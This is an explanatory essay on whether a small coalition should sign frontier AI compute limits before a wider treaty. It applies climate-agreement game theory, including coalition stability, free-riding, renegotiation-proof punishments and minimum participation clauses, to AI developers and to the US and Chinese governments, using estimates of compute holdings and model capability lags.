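# Should a Small Coalition Sign Frontier AI Compute Limits Before a Wider Treaty? What the Stability of Partial Climate Agreements Suggests

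## What a compute limit is and how few parties it would have to bind

Governments and AI companies that want to slow frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models of the day, could agree to limit the computing power that goes into it. A few of them could sign an early pact now and hope that others join later, or they could all wait for a wider treaty that covers every state able to host frontier development.

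Members of an early pact would slow down while outsiders carry on, and they may end up with less influence over the technology and little extra safety. Waiting for a wider treaty leaves everybody unrestrained until one is agreed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks that international institutions for governing AI may take years or decades to build. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow almost sixteenfold over three years of talks.

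How much an early pact could achieve depends a good deal on how many parties it has to bind, which depends on what it limits.

### Compute as something to limit

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. In a training run, a developer passes data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. At the frontier, this takes months and uses a large part of a company's chips. Belfield puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2×10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 (2023) at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

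For a data centre or a whole company, a handier measure is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common standard, usually Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100.

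*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard case for limiting compute, even though data and algorithms matter too. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so observers can detect them. Governments can deny a buyer advanced chips, which they can't do with an idea. Compute can be measured in FLOP, so an agreement can set a numerical limit. The concentrated supply chain also helps. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Belfield compares this supply chain with the one for nuclear goods. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Finally, a government can know how much compute a planned run will use before it starts, whereas people often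 learn what a model can do only after training or even release.

A compute limit treats compute as a stand-in for capability, but the two are only loosely related. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, but better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. A fixed FLOP limit therefore permits more capable models each year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one draft that would have its members meet at least once a year to revise the limit. Belfield accepts that the case for governing through compute would be much weaker if scaling laws failed, or if developers found large algorithmic improvements or good ways to spread training over many sites. Compute can be counted in principle, but no outside body yet does so. Ansari points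 out that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves.

### Four kinds of limit

The oldest and simplest idea is a cap on the size of a training run. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would prohibit any run above 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so the leading developers would have to return to roughly the scale of 2023. A cap differs from a regulatory threshold, above which training is still allowed but carries extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must meet extra requirements, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Most of the numbers in treaty proposals are also thresholds, ranging from 10²¹ FLOP (half of what GPT-2 took) to 10²⁵.

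A cap on single runs leaves out much of what developers do with their chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) repeats an estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A company could keep every run under the cap and still use most of its chips to find ways to get more out of the same amount of compute.

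A compute limit can cap the share of compute that a company spends on capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a developer that cuts this share from 66% to 20% and uses much of the rest to serve customers. They count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also helps safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, data preparation, training, and running existing models to support any of these. The company would log every workload, publish a breakdown regularly (for example, every two weeks) and have an outside auditor check it. Dean and Larsen concede that capability research is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

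Limiting the share of compute that a company spends on capability research would not limit the amount for long. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% divides the compute for that research by 3.3, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A company growing that fast would be using as much compute for capability research as before in about ten months. A pact meant to last longer would have to keep lowering the share or also cap chip-hours.

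A third proposal is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. Dean and Larsen call this an RSI deployment lag, after recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. If the period were six months, a developer that finished a model in January could sell it to customers at once, but its researchers could not use it to help build the successor until July.

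Finally, the parties could set a ceiling on measured capability, regardless of how much compute a model used. The campaign group PauseAI includes something close to this in its proposed threshold, which covers models that their developers expect to exceed GPT-4. A capability ceiling directly targets what people worry about. But PauseAI notes that capabilities are hard to predict, and they are hard to measure even afterwards. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt supplied by its Chinese developer. Signatories to a capability ceiling would have good reason to dispute whether tests should use such a prompt.

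Only the cap on run size and the cap on research share are strictly compute limits, since only they limit computing work. A developer under a waiting period could use all its chips for capability research, as long as it didn't use the newest model to do it. Under a capability ceiling, it could use any amount of compute if the scores stayed low enough. A pact could still combine these measures, and Dean and Larsen suggest that the logs they want for verifying the research share could also help verify a waiting period.

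### The developers and their chips

Belfield thought in 2024 that governing frontier AI meant governing the 5–10 biggest companies. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, published in September 2026, cover five developers, the low end of that range. Epoch AI believes these five, all American, have the most compute.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
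|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges are wide, particularly for Google DeepMind and Meta, because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research and everything else. The order may also have changed since. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and SpaceX has begun renting capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

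The medians for the five companies add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the five use about a third of it, which is consistent with the conclusion of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A pact among the five would therefore cover the companies at the frontier but leave out most of the world's AI chips, some of which are for rent.

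OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google and Meta are among both the five big users and the five big owners, so a pact that bound both groups would need eight companies, all under one government.

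### China and the open-weight models

The obvious gap in an all-American pact is China. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's count by owner puts the Chinese share at a little over 5%, but it leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI puts the median at about a third of all the compute in China, which would make the Chinese total around two million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone uses.

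China's domestic production isn't closing the gap either. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

Chinese developers are much closer to the frontier in capability than their share of chips would suggest. On Epoch AI's index of test results, every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States, but Chinese models trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Government testing in 2026 gives similar figures. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. It then found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

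These Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so the lag of the best open-weight models is largely a Chinese lag too. The most recent measurement found the shortest lag. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so American companies outside the big five could catch up as well. The gap is wider on cybersecurity tasks, where Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

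So the lag is between three and eight months, and the longer figures may deserve more weight. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on CAISI's own software engineering test, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, which makes the gap measured on those tests look shorter than it is. These comparisons also leave out any unreleased models that the leading companies are keeping in-house.

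The two governments that matter most are the United States and China, which together host about four fifths of the world's AI compute. The companies that matter most are the five American developers, plus Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and perhaps a few others in China. The remaining fifth or so of the compute is in other countries, and a wider treaty would have to deal with it, because a developer trying to escape a limit could look for chips there.

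### Why climate agreements are the comparison

Climate agreements pose the same basic problem, and economists have spent thirty years working out when countries will join them and keep to them. A country that cuts its emissions bears the cost, while every country benefits, including those that cut nothing. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride, that is, to benefit from the others' cuts without making its own, and no world authority can force it to cut. A developer or government that limits its compute is in much the same position. It gives up revenue and progress, everyone is safer if the restraint reduces the risk, and nobody can force a rival to follow. The best-known result in the climate literature is that an agreement that has to enforce itself will hold together only about three members. That is close to failure among nearly two hundred countries, but in AI the three largest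 developers in the table account for almost three quarters of the compute that all five use.

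## When an agreement enforces itself, and why the basic model predicts about three members

A court can make a company pay for breaking a contract, but nobody can force a government accused of breaking a treaty to defend itself or accept a punishment, even if another government takes it to the International Court of Justice. Scott Barrett, an economist who did much of the early work on climate treaties, starts from this point in *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources*, a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. His later article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999), adds that a country may decline to sign a treaty, and that if it does sign, the others often can't make it comply. So a treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party joins it and keeps to it out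 of its own interest.

It isn't obvious that such an agreement could exist. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this problem, each of two parties does better by not restraining itself, whatever the other does, so neither restrains itself and both end up worse off than if both had. A large enough fine for breaking a promise would solve the problem, but nobody could collect it. Economists found a partial solution by asking what the remaining members do when one leaves an agreement.

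### The stability test

The idea comes from the study of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without cutting output, so they earn more than the members. The economist George Stigler had already remarked that firms will encourage the promoter of a merger in almost every way except by joining it.

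It seems to follow that every cartel will fall apart, but d'Aspremont and colleagues noticed a gap in the argument. When a firm leaves, the cartel gets smaller and holds back less, so the price falls. A member that is thinking of leaving should therefore compare its present profit with what it would earn next to a smaller cartel. This gives two conditions for a cartel of k firms:

- **Internal stability:** a member earns at least as much as it would earn as an outsider next to a cartel of k − 1.
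- **External stability:** an outsider earns at least as much as it would earn as a member of a cartel of k + 1.

A cartel is stable if it is both internally stable, meaning no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable, meaning no outsider would gain by joining. With a finite number of identical firms, there is always at least one stable cartel. We can find one by starting with a single firm and adding others one at a time for as long as an outsider would gain by joining. Each cartel formed this way is internally stable, because the last firm to join gained by doing so. The process stops when no outsider would gain by joining or no outsiders are left, so the final cartel is also externally stable.

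In a worked example with simple demand and cost curves, d'Aspremont and colleagues found that in any industry with more than three firms, the only stable cartel has three. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel would be stable, because the price wouldn't move when one left. A cartel can hold together only if a single departure makes a noticeable difference, as the departure of one of five frontier developers certainly would.

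Environmental economists adopted the test ten years later. In *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) required a coalition of countries to be both stable and profitable, meaning that its members do better than they would with no agreement. They found that such coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied two models, one in which countries choose once whether to sign and one in which they meet repeatedly. He concluded from both that agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

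### Where the number three comes from

Take n identical players, who could be countries cutting emissions or developers holding back compute. Each chooses an amount of restraint, q, and the total is Q. Everyone benefits from the total, but each player bears the cost of its own restraint:

payoff = Q − q²/2

Cost rises with the square of restraint, so each unit costs more than the one before. The first costs ½, the second 1½ and the third 2½.

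An outsider looks only at its own payoff. At the margin, extra restraint is worth 1 to it and costs it q, so it stops at q = 1. Signatories choose together, to make their joint payoff as large as possible. Extra restraint by any one of them benefits all k of them, so each goes up to q = k. Total restraint is then k² from the signatories and n − k from the outsiders. After subtracting each player's own cost, the payoffs are:

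signatory: n − k + k²/2

outsider: k² + n − k − ½

An outsider always does better than a signatory to the same agreement. But a signatory that leaves becomes an outsider to a smaller agreement. It saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs, because its own restraint drops from k to 1. Total restraint drops by 2(k − 1). Half of that drop is the leaver's own, and the other half comes from the remaining k − 1 members, who each go down from k to k − 1. Staying is at least as good as leaving if the saving is no larger than the loss:

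(k² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(k − 1), or equivalently (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0

This holds only for k between 1 and 3, so an agreement with four or more members is never internally stable.

With five players, the numbers are as follows.

| Signatories | Total restraint | Payoff of each signatory | Payoff of each outsider | Payoff of a signatory that leaves | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – | 4.5 | – | 22.5 |
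| 2 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – | 16.5 | 62.5 |

If all five sign, each gets 12.5, compared with 4.5 if there is no agreement. But any one of them could get 16.5 by leaving. Once one has left, each remaining member gets 9 but could get 10.5 by leaving, so a second leaves too. With three members left, each gets 6.5 and would get the same by leaving. With two, a member that left would get half a unit less.

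So the third member is indifferent between staying and leaving. An agreement of two is also stable, because an outsider would gain nothing by becoming the third member. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) derives the same result from a slightly different model and lists the possible sizes as zero, two and three. Economists usually settle on three by assuming that a country joins if doing so leaves it no worse off. In practice, a small burden, such as having to admit inspectors, could push the third member out, while a small benefit to its reputation could keep it in. Losing that member would reduce total restraint from 11 to 7.

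Making the problem more serious doesn't add members to the agreement. In Barrett's general version, a unit of restraint is worth w to everyone and a parameter c sets how costly restraint is. Changing w or c multiplies every payoff by the same number, so it doesn't change whether joining is better than staying out. If all five developers came to believe that unrestrained AI was twice as dangerous, each would restrain itself twice as much, inside or outside the agreement, but there would still be three members.

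The number of players doesn't affect the result either. The agreement stays small because the threat that holds it together is weak. If a member leaves, each remaining member relaxes its restraint by one unit. The leaver can count on this because the remaining members will want to do it. But a member's savings from leaving grow with the square of the membership, while the damage it suffers from leaving grows only linearly. With four members, the savings already exceed the damage.

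### Three out of how many

With n players, full cooperation raises the joint payoff by n(n − 1)²/2 compared with no agreement. An agreement of three raises it by 6(n − 2) and an agreement of two by 2n − 3. The next table compares these gains.

| Players | Possible joint gain | Share secured by three | Share secured by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 18 | 67% | 28% |
| 5 | 40 | 45% | 18% |
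| 6 | 75 | 32% | 12% |
| 8 | 196 | 18% | 7% |
| 10 | 405 | 12% | 4% |
| 100 | 490,050 | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The ten-player row matches the example in the FAO report, where three signatories out of ten raise the joint payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, and full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. The pessimism about climate therefore comes from the number of countries. A coalition of three would secure almost half of the possible gain if there were five developers, and all of it if there were only three.

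The outcome therefore depends heavily on who counts as a player. The five American developers would get 45% of the possible gain. Adding Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI would make eight players and lower that to 18%. If the only players were the US and Chinese governments, both would sign, since each would get 2 by staying and 1.5 by leaving, and they would secure the whole gain. These figures assume identical players who only free-ride and don't race, so they are better for comparing group sizes than for forecasting.

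The joint gain also doesn't show how the benefit is divided. When three of five players sign, the joint payoff rises by 18. Each signatory gains 2 and each outsider gains 6, so two thirds of the benefit goes to the two outsiders. For anyone who cares mainly about safety, total restraint may be a better measure than the joint payoff. Full cooperation among the five would add 20 units of restraint, and an agreement of three adds 6, or 30%. The agreement achieves a larger share of the net gain, 45%, because the first units of restraint require the least sacrifice.

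### When restraint is all or nothing

Some commitments are all-or-nothing, such as a developer's commitment to observe a waiting period before using a new model in its own research. Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, give a very simple version of the stability test for such cases. Each player that restrains itself provides a benefit b to everyone, itself included, at a cost c to itself. Because c is larger than b, no player would do this alone. A coalition of k members will do it if the total benefit to each member, kb, is at least c.

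The stable coalition is then the smallest one in which each member's benefit covers its cost, so its size is c/b rounded up to a whole number. Suppose there are five players, b is 1 and c is 2.5. Three signatories get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 each, and the two outsiders get 3 each. If a signatory left, the remaining two would each face a cost of 2.5 for a benefit of 2, so they would stop as well and everyone would get nothing. Each of the three therefore stays. A fourth player would get 1.5 by joining but already gets 3 outside, so it doesn't join.

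The threat is much stronger here than in the basic model. If one member leaves, the whole agreement ends, whereas in the basic model the others only loosen their commitments a little. In the smallest coalition that makes its members better off than having no agreement, every member knows that the agreement can't survive without it.

No player wants to be one of these members, though. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, compares the decision about signing to a game of chicken, in which each player would like the other to give way. His model doesn't determine which of several identical countries will sign. But if they decide one after another, the early ones stay out, because they can see that the later ones will then have to sign to get any agreement at all. With five players and a stable size of three, the first two to decide stay out and collect 3 each. On this account,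 signing first is bad for the party that does it, although the whole group benefits when somebody signs.

### Why large agreements tend to achieve little

In the all-or-nothing version, the stable size rises with the cost of restraint, so an agreement of any size can be stable if restraint is costly enough. But the players then have less to gain from cooperating, as the next table shows for five players and a benefit of 1.

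| Cost of restraint | Stable size | Joint gain if all five restrain | Joint gain from the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17.5 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The last row, where all five sign, shows the smallest gain in the table. In an example of Barrett's, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation if each pays 149 for a benefit of 150, a gain of 1 each. The gains are small because a member stays only if its departure would make the others give up, and they would give up only if the agreement was barely worth having.

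The result also holds in a case the FAO report covers where countries can choose how much restraint to exercise and each further increase brings less benefit. Depending on the costs and benefits, any number of countries may sign, from none to all. But when there are many countries, most sign only if the gap between full cooperation and no cooperation is very small.

Kolstad and Toman coined the phrase "paradox of international agreements" in 2005, and economists use it for different things. Kováč and Schmidt mean the finding that large coalitions are stable only when they gain little, while Harstad means the contrast between the tiny coalitions in the theory and the much larger ones in the world. The two are compatible, since many large agreements may require little of their members.

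The gain from cooperation is only what an agreement achieves beyond what the parties would have done anyway, so it can be small even when the problem is important. Barrett argues that it was small in the case of the ozone layer because the benefit of banning the chemicals that destroy it was so large. Every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did.

The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of a compute limit's success. Every developer could safely sign a cap above its largest planned training run. A cap that made them all give up runs they badly wanted would do much more, but these models suggest that most would stay out or leave.

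### Repeated play and punishments that survive renegotiation

The model so far assumes that signatories always comply and that each party chooses only once. In reality, a party decides repeatedly whether to keep to a limit, and it can gain more by cheating while still a member than by leaving. In the five-player example, one of three signatories gets 6.5 whether it complies or openly leaves. If it stays and secretly cuts its restraint to one unit, the other two continue at three units each and it gets 8.5. Harstad concludes that it is arguably harder to get countries to comply than to join, because a cheat benefits from the others' full restraint until they find out.

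Repetition also gives the others a way to respond. Under the grim strategy, everyone cooperates until somebody cheats, and then nobody cooperates again. Suppose all five players have signed, so each gets 12.5 per period. A cheat gets 20.5 for one period and 4.5 in every later one, so it gains 8 once and then loses 8 in every period after that. A player does no better by cheating if it values a payoff in the next period at least half as much as the same payoff now. The FAO report shows that this threshold is one half for any number of countries, so the grim strategy seems to make full cooperation possible even among all the world's countries.

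Barrett doesn't accept this, because the punishment would hurt the punishers as much as the cheat. After one lapse, all five players would be stuck at 4.5 when they could go back to 12.5 by agreeing to overlook it. They would all want to do so, and the cheat would know that in advance, so the threat would deter nobody. He therefore requires punishments to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the parties that carry out a punishment must do at least as well from it as they would from letting the cheat off.

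His 1998 paper describes a strategy, Getting-Even, that can meet this requirement. After a party cheats, it must make amends by restraining itself for a period while the others don't. Then everyone cooperates again. During that period, the others benefit from the cheat's restraint without the burden of restraining themselves.

This works in small groups and fails in large ones. In the all-or-nothing case, with a benefit b of 1 and a cost c of 2.5, each member of a group of three gets 0.5 from cooperation and would get 1 from a period of punishing a cheat, so the members will carry out the punishment. In a group of five, each gets 2.5 from cooperation and would still get only 1 from punishing. They would rather forgive the cheat, so the agreement can't hold. In general, full cooperation among N players survives only if N is no more than 1 + c/b. Barrett proves that no other strategy does better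 in this game under the same requirements, however patient the players are. He gets the same limit on full cooperation from the one-off decision to sign.

In the basic model, where restraint comes in degrees, Getting-Even again supports an agreement of only three. If one of three signatories cheats and must then restrain itself by three units while the other two drop to one, each of those two gets 6.5, the same as from cooperation, so they lose nothing by punishing. With four signatories, a punisher would get 7.5 instead of 9 and would prefer to forgive. The parties could support a larger group by demanding a heavier penance, but the penance required rises quickly with the size of the group. To hold all five together, a cheat would have to restrain itself by nine units for a period instead of the usual five, and only a very patient party would agree to that.

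Repetition can still help a great deal in some cases. The FAO report analyzes a problem in which each unit of restraint costs the same but brings less benefit than the one before. When countries choose only once, no agreement is stable. When they choose repeatedly and care enough about the future, up to 67 can sustain full cooperation at one level of cost, and up to 102 can if the cost is about a third lower. But the paradox remains. For a given number of countries, the lower cost reduces the possible gain from cooperation by more than half, because each country would do more on its own. The calculation also gives only the largest group that can cooperate fully, so it doesn't show whether a bigger group would cooperate in part or not at all.

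There is some disagreement about how much compliance matters once a treaty has dealt with free riding. Barrett thinks that such a treaty needs no separate means of securing compliance. A cheating member can do no worse than behave as if it had left, so a threat that stops members from leaving should also stop them from cheating. This is convincing for the all-or-nothing case, where one departure ends the agreement, but less so for an agreement of three in the basic model, where the third member loses nothing by leaving and gains 2 per period by cheating secretly. How much this matters depends on how quickly the others find out and respond, since that is how long a period lasts in these models.

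## Which assumptions make stable coalitions larger or smaller

The basic model assumes that all players are identical, that they choose at the same time, that a member thinking of leaving expects the others to stay, and that everyone knows how beneficial restraint is. None of these assumptions fits AI developers very well. Economists have changed them one by one and found stable agreements of every size, from no players to all of them. In the basic model with five players, a member of the full agreement gets 12.5 but could get 16.5 by leaving, so anything that holds all five together has to outweigh that gain.

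### A cost that levels off

The limit of three members depends on how the cost of restraint rises. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, tried other cost curves while still assuming that every unit of restraint does the same amount of good. The limit drops to two if the cost of each further unit rises at an increasing rate instead of a steady one. But if the rise slows at some point, an agreement of any size can be stable.

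Suppose that the first four units cost the same as before, but that beyond four units the cost of a further unit rises only a ninth as fast. Four signatories would still choose four units each, while five would choose thirteen. If one of the five left, the other four would drop from thirteen units to four, which would hurt the leaver far more than the drop in the basic model. A member of the full agreement now gets 16.5, exactly what it would get by leaving, so the agreement holds. Each player also gets 12 more than with no agreement, so a large agreement can be both stable and worthwhile.

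A developer's costs might well level off like this. The first cuts to its capability research could make it miss the next model launch, and after that, suspending the rest may cost little more. But nobody has measured this, and the result is fragile. If the cost rose an eighth as fast instead of a ninth, a member would get 16 and would leave. An agreement of three is also stable in this example. A fourth player would lose by joining alone, so growing from three to five would require two players to join together.

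### Signatories that move first

In the basic model, an outsider chooses one unit of restraint whatever the signatories do, so it doesn't matter who moves first. The order matters if restraint has diminishing returns, because outsiders then do more when signatories do less. Signatories that commit first can therefore do less and leave outsiders to make up part of the shortfall, which makes being an outsider less attractive. In Barrett's 1994 simulations, stable agreements of this kind could include anywhere from two countries to all of them.

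Suppose each of five players runs one unit of a dangerous activity and can give up any share q of it at a cost of cq²/2. Each player suffers harm equal to half the square of the total remaining activity, which is 12.5 if nobody gives up anything. The table shows each player's loss, which is its harm plus its cost.

| Cost of restraint (c) | Loss if each acts alone | Loss if all five cooperate | Largest stable agreement | Share of the possible gain |
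|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 5 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 4 | 68% |
| 10 | 6.11 | 3.57 | 2 | 21% |

Each member of the agreement of five in the first row does better by staying, even when no country can give up more than 100% of its activity. Without that limit, if one member left, the other four would choose to give up only 71% of their activity and leave the fifth to give up 196% of its own, which is impossible. With the limit, the other four give up 97.5% each, and the leaver ends up with a loss of 0.055, which is worse than staying. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, describe how this problem divided the literature. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis found in 2006 that a stable agreement has at most four members if emissions have to stay positive. In the same year, Rubio and Ulph found larger stable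 agreements in cases where countries cut their emissions to zero, as happens in the first row.

The agreement among five players adds almost nothing, because each would have given up 98% of its activity without it. Diamantoudi and colleagues show that this holds for a wide range of cost and damage functions. Moving first supports a large coalition when countries lose so little from restraint that they would restrain themselves nearly as much on their own.

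This kind of leadership is even less promising in AI. It works only if outsiders slow down in response to the signatories speeding up, but a developer that sees its rivals speeding up is more likely to speed up too.

### Unequal players and side payments

Differences between players often make agreements smaller, according to Harstad's survey, but they also create an opportunity. If one worried player among the five in the basic model values each unit of restraint at 7, while the other four value it at 1, no agreement of two or more is stable without payments. Any of the four that signed with the worried player would be restraining itself mainly for that player's benefit, and would do better outside. If two or three of the four signed without the worried player, that player would gain by joining, and the others would then want to leave.

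Side payments can keep all five players in the coalition. If all five sign, each restrains itself by 11 units. The worried player then gets 324.5, compared with 136.5 if it left, and each of the others gets −5.5, compared with 40.5. The worried player can therefore pay each of the other four 46 to stay and still have 140.5, slightly more than it would get by leaving.

*Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies this kind of analysis to debris in space, includes a simple test of whether side payments can work. The members' total payoff must exceed the sum of what each would get by being the only one to leave. In this example the total is 302.5 and the sum is 298.5, so the agreement just passes. With five identical players the figures are 62.5 and 82.5, and no way of sharing out 62.5 would keep everybody in. Side payments work only because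 one player values restraint far more than the others do, and in this example it has to value restraint almost seven times as much.

Outsiders may also have a reason to pay signatories to stay. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes a model in which a country can be a member, a free rider or a supporter of the agreement. With eight identical countries, each of five signatories would need an extra 4 to stay, or 20 in total. The three outsiders could cover this with less than 7 each, and each would be 14 better off than if only three countries had signed. However, each outsider would prefer the other two to pay.

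In AI, the worried party could be a government that offers money or access to chips. Large differences in concern are plausible, since some developers warn of catastrophe and others dismiss the idea. But Harstad notes that payments can lead to more emissions, presumably because a country that expects payment for restraint has a reason to keep emitting until it gets an offer. A developer given chips could also become a stronger rival if it later left the coalition.

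### Looking further ahead

A member of the full agreement gets 16.5 by leaving only if the other four stay. But one of them would then leave too, so the first to leave would end up with 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gets by staying. Economists call players farsighted if they take such later exits into account, and five farsighted players can keep a full agreement stable.

With more players, the stable coalition sizes are 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20, according to calculations by Ray and Vohra that Harstad reports. If six have signed, one can leave and the other five will stay. If eight have signed, one departure sets off others until only five are left, so nobody wants to leave first. By coincidence, there are eight leading developers, or five without the three Chinese ones.

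This depends on members being confident that others would leave. If a member of the five-player agreement thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that the other four would stay together, it would gain on average by leaving. The calculation also assumes that a player that leaves can't come back. A handful of developers that watch one another closely may be better at this kind of reasoning than two hundred governments, but a company hoping that its competitors will keep restraining themselves could easily put the chance above one in three.

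The remaining members can also respond by changing how long the agreement lasts. Harstad summarizes a 2016 model of his with Marco Battaglini in which countries negotiate emission limits but decide for themselves how much to invest in clean technology. Just before a negotiation, each country has a reason to invest too little, because a country that can easily cut emissions will be asked to cut more. A long agreement avoids this "hold-up problem", as economists call it, for years, while a short one makes it worse.

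If a country that everyone expected to sign stays out, and its membership matters enough, the others sign an agreement for one period only, so that they can bring it in next time. Meanwhile they invest little in clean technology, and the absent country suffers from the extra emissions. That prospect makes the country sign at the start, so the short agreement never happens. A member will stay if the agreement has no more than 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ) members, where χ is how steeply the cost of clean technology rises, relative to the cost of using less energy, and δ is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, this allows five members when χ is 1.8, but only three when χ is 3. When χ is very low, a different limit applies, because the others would rather continue without the missing country than accept a period of low investment.

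Harstad also reports that when Eichner and Kollenbach changed the timing so that short agreements caused no hold-up problem, the coalition became small again. For the argument to apply to AI, there would have to be a similar investment that makes restraint easier for a developer and whose absence hurts outsiders. Published safety research might qualify.

It would also need a long agreement to offer as the alternative to a short one. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that under most proposals for limiting AI, the agreement would eventually end, because broad restrictions also give up benefits. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that lasts until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. In a worked example from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026),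 growing compute makes a pause unsupportable after 18.9 months. If no agreement can last much longer than that, the threat of a short one would have little effect.

### The minimum participation clause

A treaty can create a much more direct threat through a minimum participation clause, under which the agreement binds nobody until a stated number of parties have joined. If there are five players and all five must join, any one of them can prevent the agreement. When the other four have signed, the fifth gets 12.5 by signing. If it refuses, it gets 4.5 because its refusal releases the others, instead of the 16.5 it would get if they remained bound.

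If the clause requires four signatories, four players sign and get 9 each. None of them will back out, since a player that did would get only 4.5. The fifth stays out and gets 16.5. A player voting on the clause without knowing whether it would be the one to stay out should vote to require five signatories, because it would expect 12.5 on average from that rule and 10.5 from requiring four.

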